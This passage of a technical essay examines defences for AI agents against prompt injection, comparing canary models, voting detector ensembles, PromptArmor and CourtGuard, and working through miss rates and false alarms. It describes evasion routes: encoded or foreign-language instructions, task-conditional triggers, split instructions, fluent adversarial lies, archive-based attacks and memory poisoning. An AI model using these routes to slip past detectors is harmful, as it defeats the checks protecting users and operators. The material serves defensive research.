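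GitHub Next's package results are for Python, while the running example is an npm package, which has a different settings file and runs code differently at installation. The harmful and harmless diffs also come from different sources, so they may differ in size or project maturity. A detector could have sorted them by those differences without recognising anything malicious.

### What three votes are worth

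Suppose each detector misses a share p of harmful items, independently of the others. The gate lets a harmful item through if exactly two detectors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 5%, this comes to 0.71% + 0.01%, or about 0.7%, which is about a seventh of the miss rate of a single detector. The same formula applies to false alarms, so if each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, a gate that requires two "harmful" votes flags about 0.7% of them. If one vote were enough to block, only 0.01% of harmful items would get through, but the gate would flag 14% of harmless ones.

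All of this depends on the detectors making mistakes on different items. If they always miss the same attacks, the gate's miss rate stays at 5% and the second and third detectors only add compute.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. As a simple model, suppose that in a share r of cases all three detectors succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they err independently. The gate then misses

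r × 5% + (1 − r) × 0.7%

In this model, r is also the correlation between any two detectors' errors. With r = 0.39, a value from one of the studies below, the gate misses about 2.4% of harmful items. That is half the miss rate of a single detector, but more than three times the rate if the detectors' errors were independent.

An average miss rate of 5% may mean that all three detectors catch most attacks easily but nearly always miss one particular kind. An attacker who discovers that kind can use it every time. If each detector independently misses such attacks more than half the time, a majority vote does worse than a single detector. For example, if each misses 60% of them, the vote misses about 65%.

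### Do different model families make different mistakes?

Developers hope to reduce these shared errors by choosing models from different companies. Models from one family have similar training data and methods, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among models that share a developer or a base architecture. But it also finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so a defender who picks the best model from each company may get less variety than expected.

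Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much variety there is. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

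effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Three detectors with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent detectors. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

Judging sentence pairs is very different from detecting malware, and people disagree about many of the pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But a similar pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

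There is less evidence from security, and it is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) studies attacks on models that act as judges. In its preliminary experiments, committees of models from different families reduced the attacks' success much more than committees from a single family. But Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families, so an attacker can sometimes fool different families with the same text.

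Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, come closest to testing a voting gate. They combined models to detect attacks among 929 prompts, with harmless ones taken from Singapore's public-service chatbots, and used weighted scores instead of a simple vote. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The best single model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. Only two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair they contained, and no group of four beat the best group of three it contained. The best pair came from a single company, so mixing companies doesn't guarantee a better result, and it makes more sense to test which models catch each other's misses.

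GitHub Next compared ensembles of models from one family with ensembles that mix families, and writes that the comparison "suggests that cross-family diversity still matters". The published table has results only for the mixed ensembles, so readers can't tell how much the mixing contributed. GitHub Next lists tracking correlated failures across families as future work.

### PromptArmor: removing the suspected text

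Like CheckTool's cleaning option, *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove a planted instruction and keep the rest of the content. It uses an off-the-shelf model to check whether a text contains an injected prompt and, if so, to copy out the injected part. A program then searches the original for those words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the passage. The main agent receives the rest.

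In the package update, this would ideally delete the README note and leave the line in package.json for the main agent to examine. But this works only if the checking model copies out the right passage. If it copies too much, the main agent loses legitimate content, and if it copies too little, part of the attack remains.

The Mistral-7B model in the DataSentinel experiments flagged nearly every clean text when asked for a direct verdict. Shi and colleagues argue that such failures came from older models and careless prompts, and their results on AgentDojo support this. With GPT-4.1 as the checking model, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 55% to zero, and the agent completed 72% of its tasks under attack, up from 64%. DataSentinel missed 49% of the contaminated results on the same benchmark, far more than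 on the short texts its developers used.

The wording of the prompt matters most for weaker models. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated results when asked about prompt injection without a definition, a term it didn't recognize. Adding a definition to the prompt reduced the misses to 16% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11%.

Shi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which a program generated new attack templates and kept those that worked best against an agent defended by PromptArmor. Only 0.34% of these attacks succeeded. But the same templates succeeded only 37% of the time against an agent with no defence, compared with 70% for templates developed without PromptArmor in place. The search seems to have found fairly weak attacks, so the 0.34% figure may not show how well PromptArmor resists stronger ones.

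An independent test in *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) was much less favourable to PromptArmor, which reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo only from 22% to 14% or 15%. It did better on a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, where the rate fell from 31% to 8%. But on six sets of long documents with two attacks each, the rate fell by three percentage points or less in eleven of the twelve cases. Wang and colleagues were comparing PromptArmor with their own defence, and PromptArmor's performance varies a great deal with the choice of checking model, so their setup may partly explain the weaker results. The weakness on long documents still matters for package review, where diffs can be very long. GitHub Next's inputs averaged about 32,000 tokens with the premium model, and GitHub Next lists better ways of dividing up the input as future work.

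### CourtGuard: arguing before the verdict

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) also uses three model calls, but only one of them gives a verdict. One model argues that a prompt is harmless, another argues that it is an injection, and a third, the judge, decides after considering both arguments. The researchers used small models because they wanted a detector that organisations with sensitive data could run on their own computers. For comparison, they also asked each model for a verdict without the two arguments.

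| Model | Attack emails caught: direct verdict | Attack emails caught: CourtGuard | Harmless prompts passed: direct verdict | Harmless prompts passed: CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17% | 26% | 99% | 99% |

The attack emails are a sample of 5,000 from a public injection contest. The harmless prompts contain words that often appear in attacks, which makes them a good test for false alarms. The debate reduced false alarms for two of the three models, but those two then missed many more attacks. On a third dataset, which mixes harmless prompts with jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), all three models again caught fewer attacks with the debate. The size of Gemma's drop is uncertain because the paper gives both 65% and 83% as the share of attacks that CourtGuard caught.

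Wu and Maslowski suggest that a model giving a direct verdict tends to assume the answer from the start, while the judge has to consider both possibilities. Another likely reason is that the defence model supplies an innocent explanation for every attack, even the obvious ones, and a small judge may accept it. The arguments are also free text written by models that have just read the attack, so an attacker could influence the judge through them. In GitHub Next's design, by contrast, the detectors pass only their verdicts to the coordinator.

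The researchers conclude that CourtGuard is generally the worse detector and not robust enough to fully protect a system. They also note that a check can take several seconds on a local computer, and that they tested only fixed, single-message attacks from public datasets. The debate mostly reduces false alarms but increases misses, which is a poor exchange for a gate in front of a powerful agent, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

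### How the judged text can sway the judge

A canary that gives a verdict reads the suspect content in the same prompt as its instructions, so an injection can affect it too. An attacker can try to dictate the verdict, as in the README note, or surround the attack with context that makes it look legitimate.

Text inside the content may sway a canary's vote, as it can with models that grade other models' answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys attacks of this kind on grading models. Some researchers found short phrases that raised the scores given by a small model, and the same phrases then worked on much larger ones. Others used automated search to produce attacks that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. Attackers who could alter the grading model's instructions did 15 percentage points better on average than those who could only write the graded content. An attacker facing a canary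 can normally only write the content.

These success rates may overstate the danger, because graders are usually set up for honest work, while a canary's instructions can warn it about manipulation. PromptArmor's evaluation is consistent with this: GPT-4.1 followed 55% of the attacks when it was the agent, but missed almost none when Shi and colleagues asked it to look for them. The attackers wrote those texts to redirect an agent, though, so the result may not carry over to texts written to win a "harmless" verdict. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changing the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so an operator who rewrites a harm policy should repeat the tests.

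## Should the canary be a weaker or a stronger model than the agent it protects?

Developers disagree about how capable a canary should be. Roli Bosch of Hermes Labs gave little-canary a model with 1.5 billion parameters because a weak model is easier to compromise and the compromise is easier to detect. The canary-scan README, which Pkg Stats reproduces, gives the same reason and recommends models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. It advises against frontier models and those with 70 billion parameters or more because they resist injection too well to be good detectors.

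OpenClaw warns operators not to use older, weaker or smaller models for agents with tools or for untrusted inboxes. GitHub Next's results also slightly favour the stronger model, since one premium model missed three harmful inputs and the best group of three cheap models missed four.

### The condition a behavioural canary has to meet

A behavioural canary does a simple task, such as repeating a key, while a program watches for odd behaviour. It protects the main agent only if every text that misleads the main agent also visibly disturbs the canary. If M is the set of texts that mislead the main agent and D is the set that visibly disturb the canary, the condition is

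M ⊆ D

Attacks in M but not in D get through. An easily misled canary makes D larger, but D may still miss part of M, because a model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it. Small models tend to be easier to mislead than large ones, but they also understand less. The table shows what can happen to different versions of the README note in the package update.

| The attacker's note | Stronger main agent | Weaker canary | Result |
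|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | May follow it | Follows it and abandons its task | Flagged |
| A language the canary barely knows | Understands it and may follow it | Carries on with its task | Missed |
| Encoded text | May decode and follow it | Sees meaningless characters | Missed |
| Parts spread across a long diff | May connect them | Loses track of the earlier parts | Missed |
| An order that applies only during a package review | Is doing a review, so may follow it | Is repeating a key, so the order doesn't apply | Missed, whatever the canary's size |

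In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify injections along nine dimensions that cover several of these cases. They note that an agent may understand languages or encodings that its detector doesn't, but that encoding doesn't guarantee success, because a detector can reject suspicious text without being able to read it. An echo test might do this by accident if a small model garbles a long encoded string while copying it. Attackers can also split an instruction across several documents that look harmless separately, which a canary that reads one document at a time may miss.

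The public contest that OpenClaw cites gives a rough idea of how often the condition holds. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of the 44 that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. This supports Bosch's argument, since much of what worked on the strongest model also worked on weaker ones, as did many other attacks. But between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 failed on any given weaker model.

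That gap is partly due to chance, because many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally misled. A failed attack might also change a canary's behavior enough to raise an alarm. But the gap in understanding could be much wider in practice, because even the smallest open-weight model in the contest had 70 billion parameters, nearly fifty times as many as little-canary's model.

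The models in the contest also all did the same job, whereas a canary's task differs from the main agent's. Using the same model in both roles therefore doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, as Liu and colleagues found with injection-resistant models.

### How weak is too weak?

A canary can also be too weak to do its own task. In March 2026, the developer of canary-scan tested three small models with the tool's calibration command, which asks a model to copy 20 clean texts.

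| Model | Clean texts copied exactly (echo fidelity) | Clean texts that led to a decoy tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | 95% | 0% |
| Trinity Mini | 55% | 5% |
| LFM 2.5 1.2B | 30% | 0% |

Canary-scan's default model is Step 3.5 Flash. LFM 2.5 made things up and stripped out formatting even when it copied clean texts. Canary-scan can't distinguish these errors from the effects of an attack, because in both cases the copy doesn't match the original. With LFM 2.5 as the canary and no further adjustment, it would have flagged 70% of the clean texts.

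An alarm from such a canary is very weak evidence of an attack. Suppose one text in 100 contains an attack and the canary flags every attack. If it also flags 5% of clean texts, about one alarm in six is real. If it flags 70% of clean texts, only about one in 70 is real, which is barely better than picking texts at random.

According to the README, users should choose a model that copies more than 85% of clean texts exactly. That threshold may be too low for long documents, because canary-scan splits them into overlapping pieces and flags the whole document if any piece fails. A document of about 11,600 characters makes ten pieces. If each clean piece passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole document passes only 60% of the time, and at 85% per piece this falls to 20%. Real failures aren't independent, and users can tell the program to ignore a model's known habits, so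 the true figures may be better, but a package diff can be much longer than ten pieces.

With only 20 texts per model, the percentages are also very rough. A score of 19 correct copies out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Because the calibration contains no attacks, it measures only false alarms. It doesn't test the README's claim that gullible models detect more injections, though the claim is plausible.

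A good behavioural canary needs to be both obedient and competent, and Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel to be both. A model chosen only for its small size may be obedient, but it may also fail at the task or not understand the attack.

### How resistance varies between models

OpenClaw bases its warning on the public contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which harmful action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues also asked companies to turn off any separate filters. They therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate for normal use.

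Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The success rate was 0.5% on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. But across all the models, the link between capability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability.

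Newer models show the same mixed pattern. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a follow-up benchmark to the contest, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
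| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An attacker with a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. The results for the three GPT-5.6 models support OpenClaw's advice to choose the best model in a family. But Anthropic was comparing its own model with competitors' models, and it used a fixed set of attacks. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

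Anthropic's browser test gave a very different ranking. Professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, 0.93% of the attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5, but 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had been more resistant than Sonnet 5 on the fixed benchmark, but here it was about 32 times as vulnerable. (These figures are for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason before answering.)

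Even the effect of extended thinking depends on the test. Turning it on cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tasks, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. An operator choosing a canary should therefore test the model with the settings and kind of content it will have in use, rather than rely on its name or a single benchmark.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's strongest setup, auto mode, checks incoming content for injections and blocks dangerous tool calls. With it, no browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and only 0.08% succeeded against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* leads with Opus 5's zero success rate, but without safeguards at least one attack succeeded against the model in 11 of the 129 environments. Security expert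 Bruce Schneier is more cautious in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He thinks that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

Resistance has continued to improve since then, at least by Anthropic's account. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model had similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

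The same comparison is hard to make for other companies from their own documents. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by mid-2026. Anthropic reported tests in four settings for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks in a single setting. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported AgentDojo results for its open-weight models.

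### Choosing a model for each job

Much of the disagreement arises because canaries do different jobs. Bosch and the developer of canary-scan want a model whose failure reveals an attack, so low resistance to attack helps them. GitHub Next's detectors have to recognise the attack and give the right verdict, and OpenClaw's reader has to report accurately what a stranger wrote. A model that is easy to mislead is a risk in both these jobs, because the system acts on what the model reports.

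The evidence on canaries that give verdicts mostly supports using strong models. In the PromptArmor experiments, for example, GPT-4.1 missed far fewer injections than GPT-3.5. But a low attack success rate against a model in an injection contest doesn't prove that the model will be a good judge. It could resist every order in a package update and still accept the README's claim that the install script is safe. Operators should therefore test a judge on how many harmful items it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

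This distinction also helps explain OpenClaw's advice on small models. If operators must use one, OpenClaw recommends read-only tools, strong sandboxing (isolating the agent from the rest of the computer) and strict lists of what the agent may access. These precautions don't make the model's summaries more accurate, so a reader agent needs a capable model even when it has no tools.

The model size that developers recommend for a behavioural canary is a compromise, because a larger model understands more attacks but may resist them. For a judge, the strongest available model may be the one the main agent already uses, in which case the same misleading text could fool both the judge and the agent.

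An operator could also use both kinds of canary and block the content if either raises an alarm. In the package update, a small behavioural canary might catch the README note by following it. A strong judge could understand a note that the small model doesn't, and could also examine the install script, which contains no instruction for a canary to follow. But false alarms would also add up. If the behavioural canary flags 5% of clean updates and the judge flags 1%, the gate could block up to 6% of them. GitHub Next's published results don't include such a combination, so they don't show whether catching more attacks would justify the delays to clean updates.

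## What does a clean result from a canary prove?

A clean result records a single reading. One model received one piece of text with one prompt, and it did nothing that the surrounding program treats as a warning. Operators usually want to conclude more than that: the canary was unaffected, so the main agent can safely work on the content. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The canary and the main agent receive the same content in the same form.
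- The content affects a model in the same way during the check as during real work.
- The attack works by giving a model instructions.
- Nothing harmful becomes readable only later, when the main agent opens, decodes or runs something.

All four assumptions can fail even if the canary works as its developers intended. The assumption about instructions matters most for behavioural canaries, but the other three matter just as much for canaries that vote on the content as for behavioural ones.

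### The same content in the same form

A web page can change between two visits, and a server can send different pages to different visitors. If the canary and the main agent each fetch the page, a clean result applies only to the canary's copy. Packages have the same problem if the canary reads the diff for one release and the main agent then installs whatever release is newest. A program can prevent this by saving one copy, computing its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes), and giving the main agent only a copy with the same hash.

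Two models can receive different text from the same file. A browser doesn't display HTML comments, for example, but an agent may read them in the source code. Chang and colleagues treat this visibility as a separate dimension of an attack. They are mainly concerned with human reviewers, but a canary that receives only the displayed text can't see the hidden text either.

Length can also cause a mismatch. The fifteen detectors that Liu tested accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a typical package diff. The software has to cut or split anything longer, so no detector reads the whole text at once.

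Even the formatting around an attack can affect whether it is detected. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, an injection benchmark, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of an agent's tools, which consists of records and lists. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the instructions gave it no advantage when they appeared in a different format.

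A defender can check that the canary and the main agent receive the same text by logging the exact text given to each and comparing the two. The canary should read the content after the last step that converts, shortens or reformats it, since any later step could change the text the main agent receives.

### The check and the real task

An injected instruction that applies only during a package review won't be triggered by asking a canary to repeat a key. Chang and colleagues attribute this weakness to checks that have a known answer and to checks that hide the user's real task from the model. The condition may also be a later event. In a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the harmful step came only after the user had replied to the assistant. A canary that reads a document once and never receives a reply could not have triggered that step.

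Defenders can make the check more like the real work by giving the canary the main agent's usual task, with dummy data and no working tools, and by repeating the check with several different tasks. They can also collect attacks that succeed against the main agent in its normal setting and count how many disturb the canary. Even then, a clean result wouldn't rule out an attack, because nobody can test every condition that an attacker might choose.

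Chang and colleagues also warn that a correct answer doesn't rule out unauthorised side effects. An attack can leave the assigned task intact and add something to it. A program that checks only for the expected answer would miss the addition, so the program should examine everything the canary produced.

### When the attacker wants the same task done wrongly

An attack doesn't need an instruction when the user and the attacker both want the model to classify sentiment. DataSentinel missed 87% of the optimised attacks in this case, and Liu and colleagues report that the main model gave the attacker's preferred answer every time.

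Sharing a task with the user was not enough to evade detection. Liu and colleagues also tried two hand-written adaptive attacks on the same pair of tasks. Both contained an explicit instruction, and DataSentinel caught every attempt. In the optimised attack, by contrast, the attacker could alter the entire text.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by comparing it to adversarial examples, a much older problem in machine learning. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model does its assigned task but gets the wrong answer, as when an image classifier labels a panda as a monkey. Known-answer detection misses this kind of attack because it only checks whether the model has abandoned its task. Training the canary to follow planted instructions more readily can't help much if the input contains no instruction to follow.

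The 87% figure comes from one pair of tasks, with short texts and an attacker who had full access to both models, so it is not a general miss rate for this kind of attack. But package review and many other jobs for a main agent have the same structure. For example, a user may ask for the total on an invoice when the attacker wants a lower total.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a detector could also consider the quality of the text, since altered text may not read naturally. That might expose machine-optimised wording, but not a fluent lie. To check important claims, a defender needs evidence from outside the content. A reviewer of the package update could compare the release with the project's public source code, and a payment system could compare an invoice with the original order.

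### Harm that the canary could not have read

In the package update, the new line in package.json only names a script. If the script downloads more code when it runs, that code isn't in the diff, so a clean result can't cover it.

Opening a file can itself be harmful. *Step-Zero Attack* (Qin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents only the location of a compressed archive, whose listing understated the size of the unpacked data. Each archive had a harmless twin with the same listing, and neither contained any instruction to a model. The researchers tested 42 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. In 32 of them, the agent unpacked more than the 4 MiB limit, and in 26 it did so before the model had read any of the files. None of the harmless twins exceeded the limit.

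The damage in these tests was slight. Four MiB is very little disk space, the agents didn't know about the limit, and they also exceeded it when an archive truthfully declared its large size. But the harmful archive and its twin had the same listing, so a canary that reads only the listing must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

Qin and colleagues put their main defence in the tool that opens the archive, which counts the bytes as it writes them and stops at a limit. Agents without this defence exceeded the limit in all 28 runs of one test. None did when they used the protected tool, and they still finished 25 of 28 extraction tasks. The tool can't limit an agent that opens the file another way.

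Defenders should therefore send everything the main agent opens, decodes or downloads through the canary as new untrusted content. The opening step needs its own limits, since it happens before any model can read the contents. Anything the agent saves needs checking too. Chang and colleagues note that a malicious rule stored in an agent's memory may come back in a later session as trusted guidance, even if someone has since deleted the original document.

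### How much a clean result changes the odds

Suppose that all four assumptions hold and that a canary does as well in use as in its test. What a clean result or an alarm means still depends on how common attacks are. GitHub Next's cheaper ensemble, with GPT-5 mini as one of its three detectors, missed 4 of 295 harmful inputs and blocked 3 of 295 harmless ones. Imagine that it screens 100,000 items, of which 100 are harmful:

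- Harmful items that pass: 100 × 4/295 ≈ 1.4
- Harmful items blocked: 100 − 1.4 = 98.6
- Harmless items blocked: 99,900 × 3/295 ≈ 1,016
- Share of blocks that are correct: 98.6 / (98.6 + 1,016) ≈ 9%

In GitHub Next's test, 291 of the 294 blocks (99%) were correct. Both calculations use the same detectors and error rates. They differ only in the share of harmful items, which was half in the test and is one in 1,000 here.

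The same calculation works for clean results. If FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate, then

odds of harm after a clean result = odds of harm before × FNR / (1 − FPR)

A clean result from this ensemble divides the odds of harm by about 73. That estimate rests on only four misses, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 30 to 250.

| Share of items that are harmful | Blocks that are correct | Clean items that are harmful |
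|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test) | 99% | 1 in 74 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 in 7,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 73,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 730,000 |

The real share depends on where the content comes from. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) use 1 in 100 for their cost estimates, which they describe as close to an estimate for résumés and higher than estimates for web pages.

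Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens to blocked items. If a person reviews them, the gate is very useful, because it reduces 100,000 items to about 1,115 that include nearly all the attacks. However, reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving items without looking closely. If nobody reviews the blocked items, the gate discards about ten legitimate items for every attack it stops.

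False alarms block more tasks when an agent needs several items to finish each one. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the harmless tool outputs it required. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. Even a detector with a false alarm rate of 3 in 295 would block about 10% of harmless tasks that need ten items each, if the false alarms were independent.

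### What zero false alarms in 295 items allows

GitHub Next's better cheap ensemble blocked none of the 295 harmless inputs. That doesn't mean its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 295 independent items would be

0.99²⁹⁵ ≈ 5%

So an error rate of nearly 1% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the upper limit for the error rate after n items without an error is about 3/n, which here is 3/295, or about 1%. In the example with 100,000 items, this ensemble could therefore block around 1,000 harmless ones, about as many as the cheaper one.

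The comparison between the two ensembles is just as uncertain. Together they produced three false alarms, all from the cheaper one. If both had the same underlying false-alarm rate, all three would still come from a single ensemble about a quarter of the time.

If one item in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who wants at least half of all blocked items to be harmful needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% or lower. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Ordinary traffic can easily supply them, but someone has to check that they are harmless.

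### Attackers who adapt

More harmless items won't correct a miss rate measured on the wrong attacks. The 1.4% in the example comes from a fixed dataset, and an attacker who studies the gate may succeed much more often. The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero.

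The researchers gave themselves large computing resources because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Their figures therefore don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. But they do show that a success rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

Known-answer detection has the same problem. Choudhary and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker reduced its detection rate to as low as 1.5%. If the gate in the example caught only 1.5% of attacks, 98.5 of the 100 harmful items would pass, and about one clean item in 1,000 would be harmful, the same as with no gate. The operator would still have to deal with 1,016 false alarms.

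Repeated attempts help attackers even if they learn nothing from them. If a gate misses 1.4% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 different versions has about an even chance of getting at least one through. In the public LLMail-Inject challenge, participants attacked an email assistant protected by various defences. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 0.81% of the submissions fully succeeded in the first phase and 0.34% in the second. The dataset contains more than 200,000 attacks, so even these low rates amount to hundreds of successes.

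Accuracy is a poor measure at these rates because a program that predicted failure for every submission would be right more than 99% of the time but would identify none of the successful attacks.

A sound test gives attackers a description of the defence, a way to see whether each attempt passed, and enough attempts to improve. It should report how many attempts they made, because a canary with a low miss rate per attempt will probably stop an attacker who has one try but may not stop one who has a thousand. The test should also count an attack as successful only if it passes the canary and harms the main agent. Otherwise, testers may count texts that pass only because they are harmless.

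### Attacks of kinds the test left out

Even a persistent attacker tests only the routes that the evaluation allows. Chang and colleagues compared nine injection benchmarks and found that most concentrate on attacks that use a single piece of visible, readable text, with no condition attached and no lasting effect on the agent. Together, the nine benchmarks left 13% of the possible pairs of attack properties untested. The researchers then modified 40 cases from AgentDojo's office tasks to cover some of the gaps, and some attacks succeeded that hadn't succeeded in the selected original cases.

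Liu found that detection rates carry over badly from one benchmark to another. He ranked the detectors on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A detector called Prismor caught 72% of the injections on AgentDojo but 15% on τ-bench.

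False alarms were more consistent, with a value of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. An operator can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms from a similar agent's data, but needs attacks from the actual setting to learn about its misses. Ordinary prose isn't similar enough for either purpose. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo and 67% on τ-bench.

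Training data can make a detector look better than it is. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which helps explain why it led on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. It had learned from other inputs in the style of an agent's tools. It caught 82% of the injections on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench with almost no false alarms, but only 38% of those on BIPIA.

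A defender should therefore find out what a detector's developers trained it on, and exclude at least one type of content from all tuning. A team that adjusts its canary on emails and web pages could save package diffs for the final test. The team should also list every route by which text reaches the main agent, since a canary that reads only documents won't detect an attack that arrives through a tool description or a stored memory.

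### Harmless items that resemble attacks

A detector can get good results by recognising features that merely accompany attacks, such as certain words. Harmless text may contain the same words, as a security manual does when it describes prompt injection. The NotInject benchmark collects harmless texts with such trigger words for this reason. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that fine-tuned detectors scored harmless texts with security vocabulary as almost certain injections, although the texts did not try to override anything. One of its sets has 872 difficult harmless items from outside sources. A detector's F1 score on ordinary test data did not reveal these false alarms.

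In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath investigated the problem more closely by studying linear probes, simple classifiers that read the main agent's internal state while it works. Unlike a canary, a probe doesn't use a separate model to read the content first. But developers use probes in a similar way, to decide which tool outputs need a slower and more expensive check, and poorly chosen test data can mislead both probes and canaries.

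The usual evaluation takes its attack examples from moments just after an agent has read an injection, and its harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only position and length, with no access to the words or the model. On applications in its training data, it scored 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect sorting, and the standard probes scored hardly any better.

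The researchers then built **matched negatives**, harmless examples identical to an attack except for the malicious request. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A harmless look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains an innocent notice. They trained the same kind of classifier with and without these examples, using six open models as agents. They also tested both versions on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Neither version's training data included such instructions.

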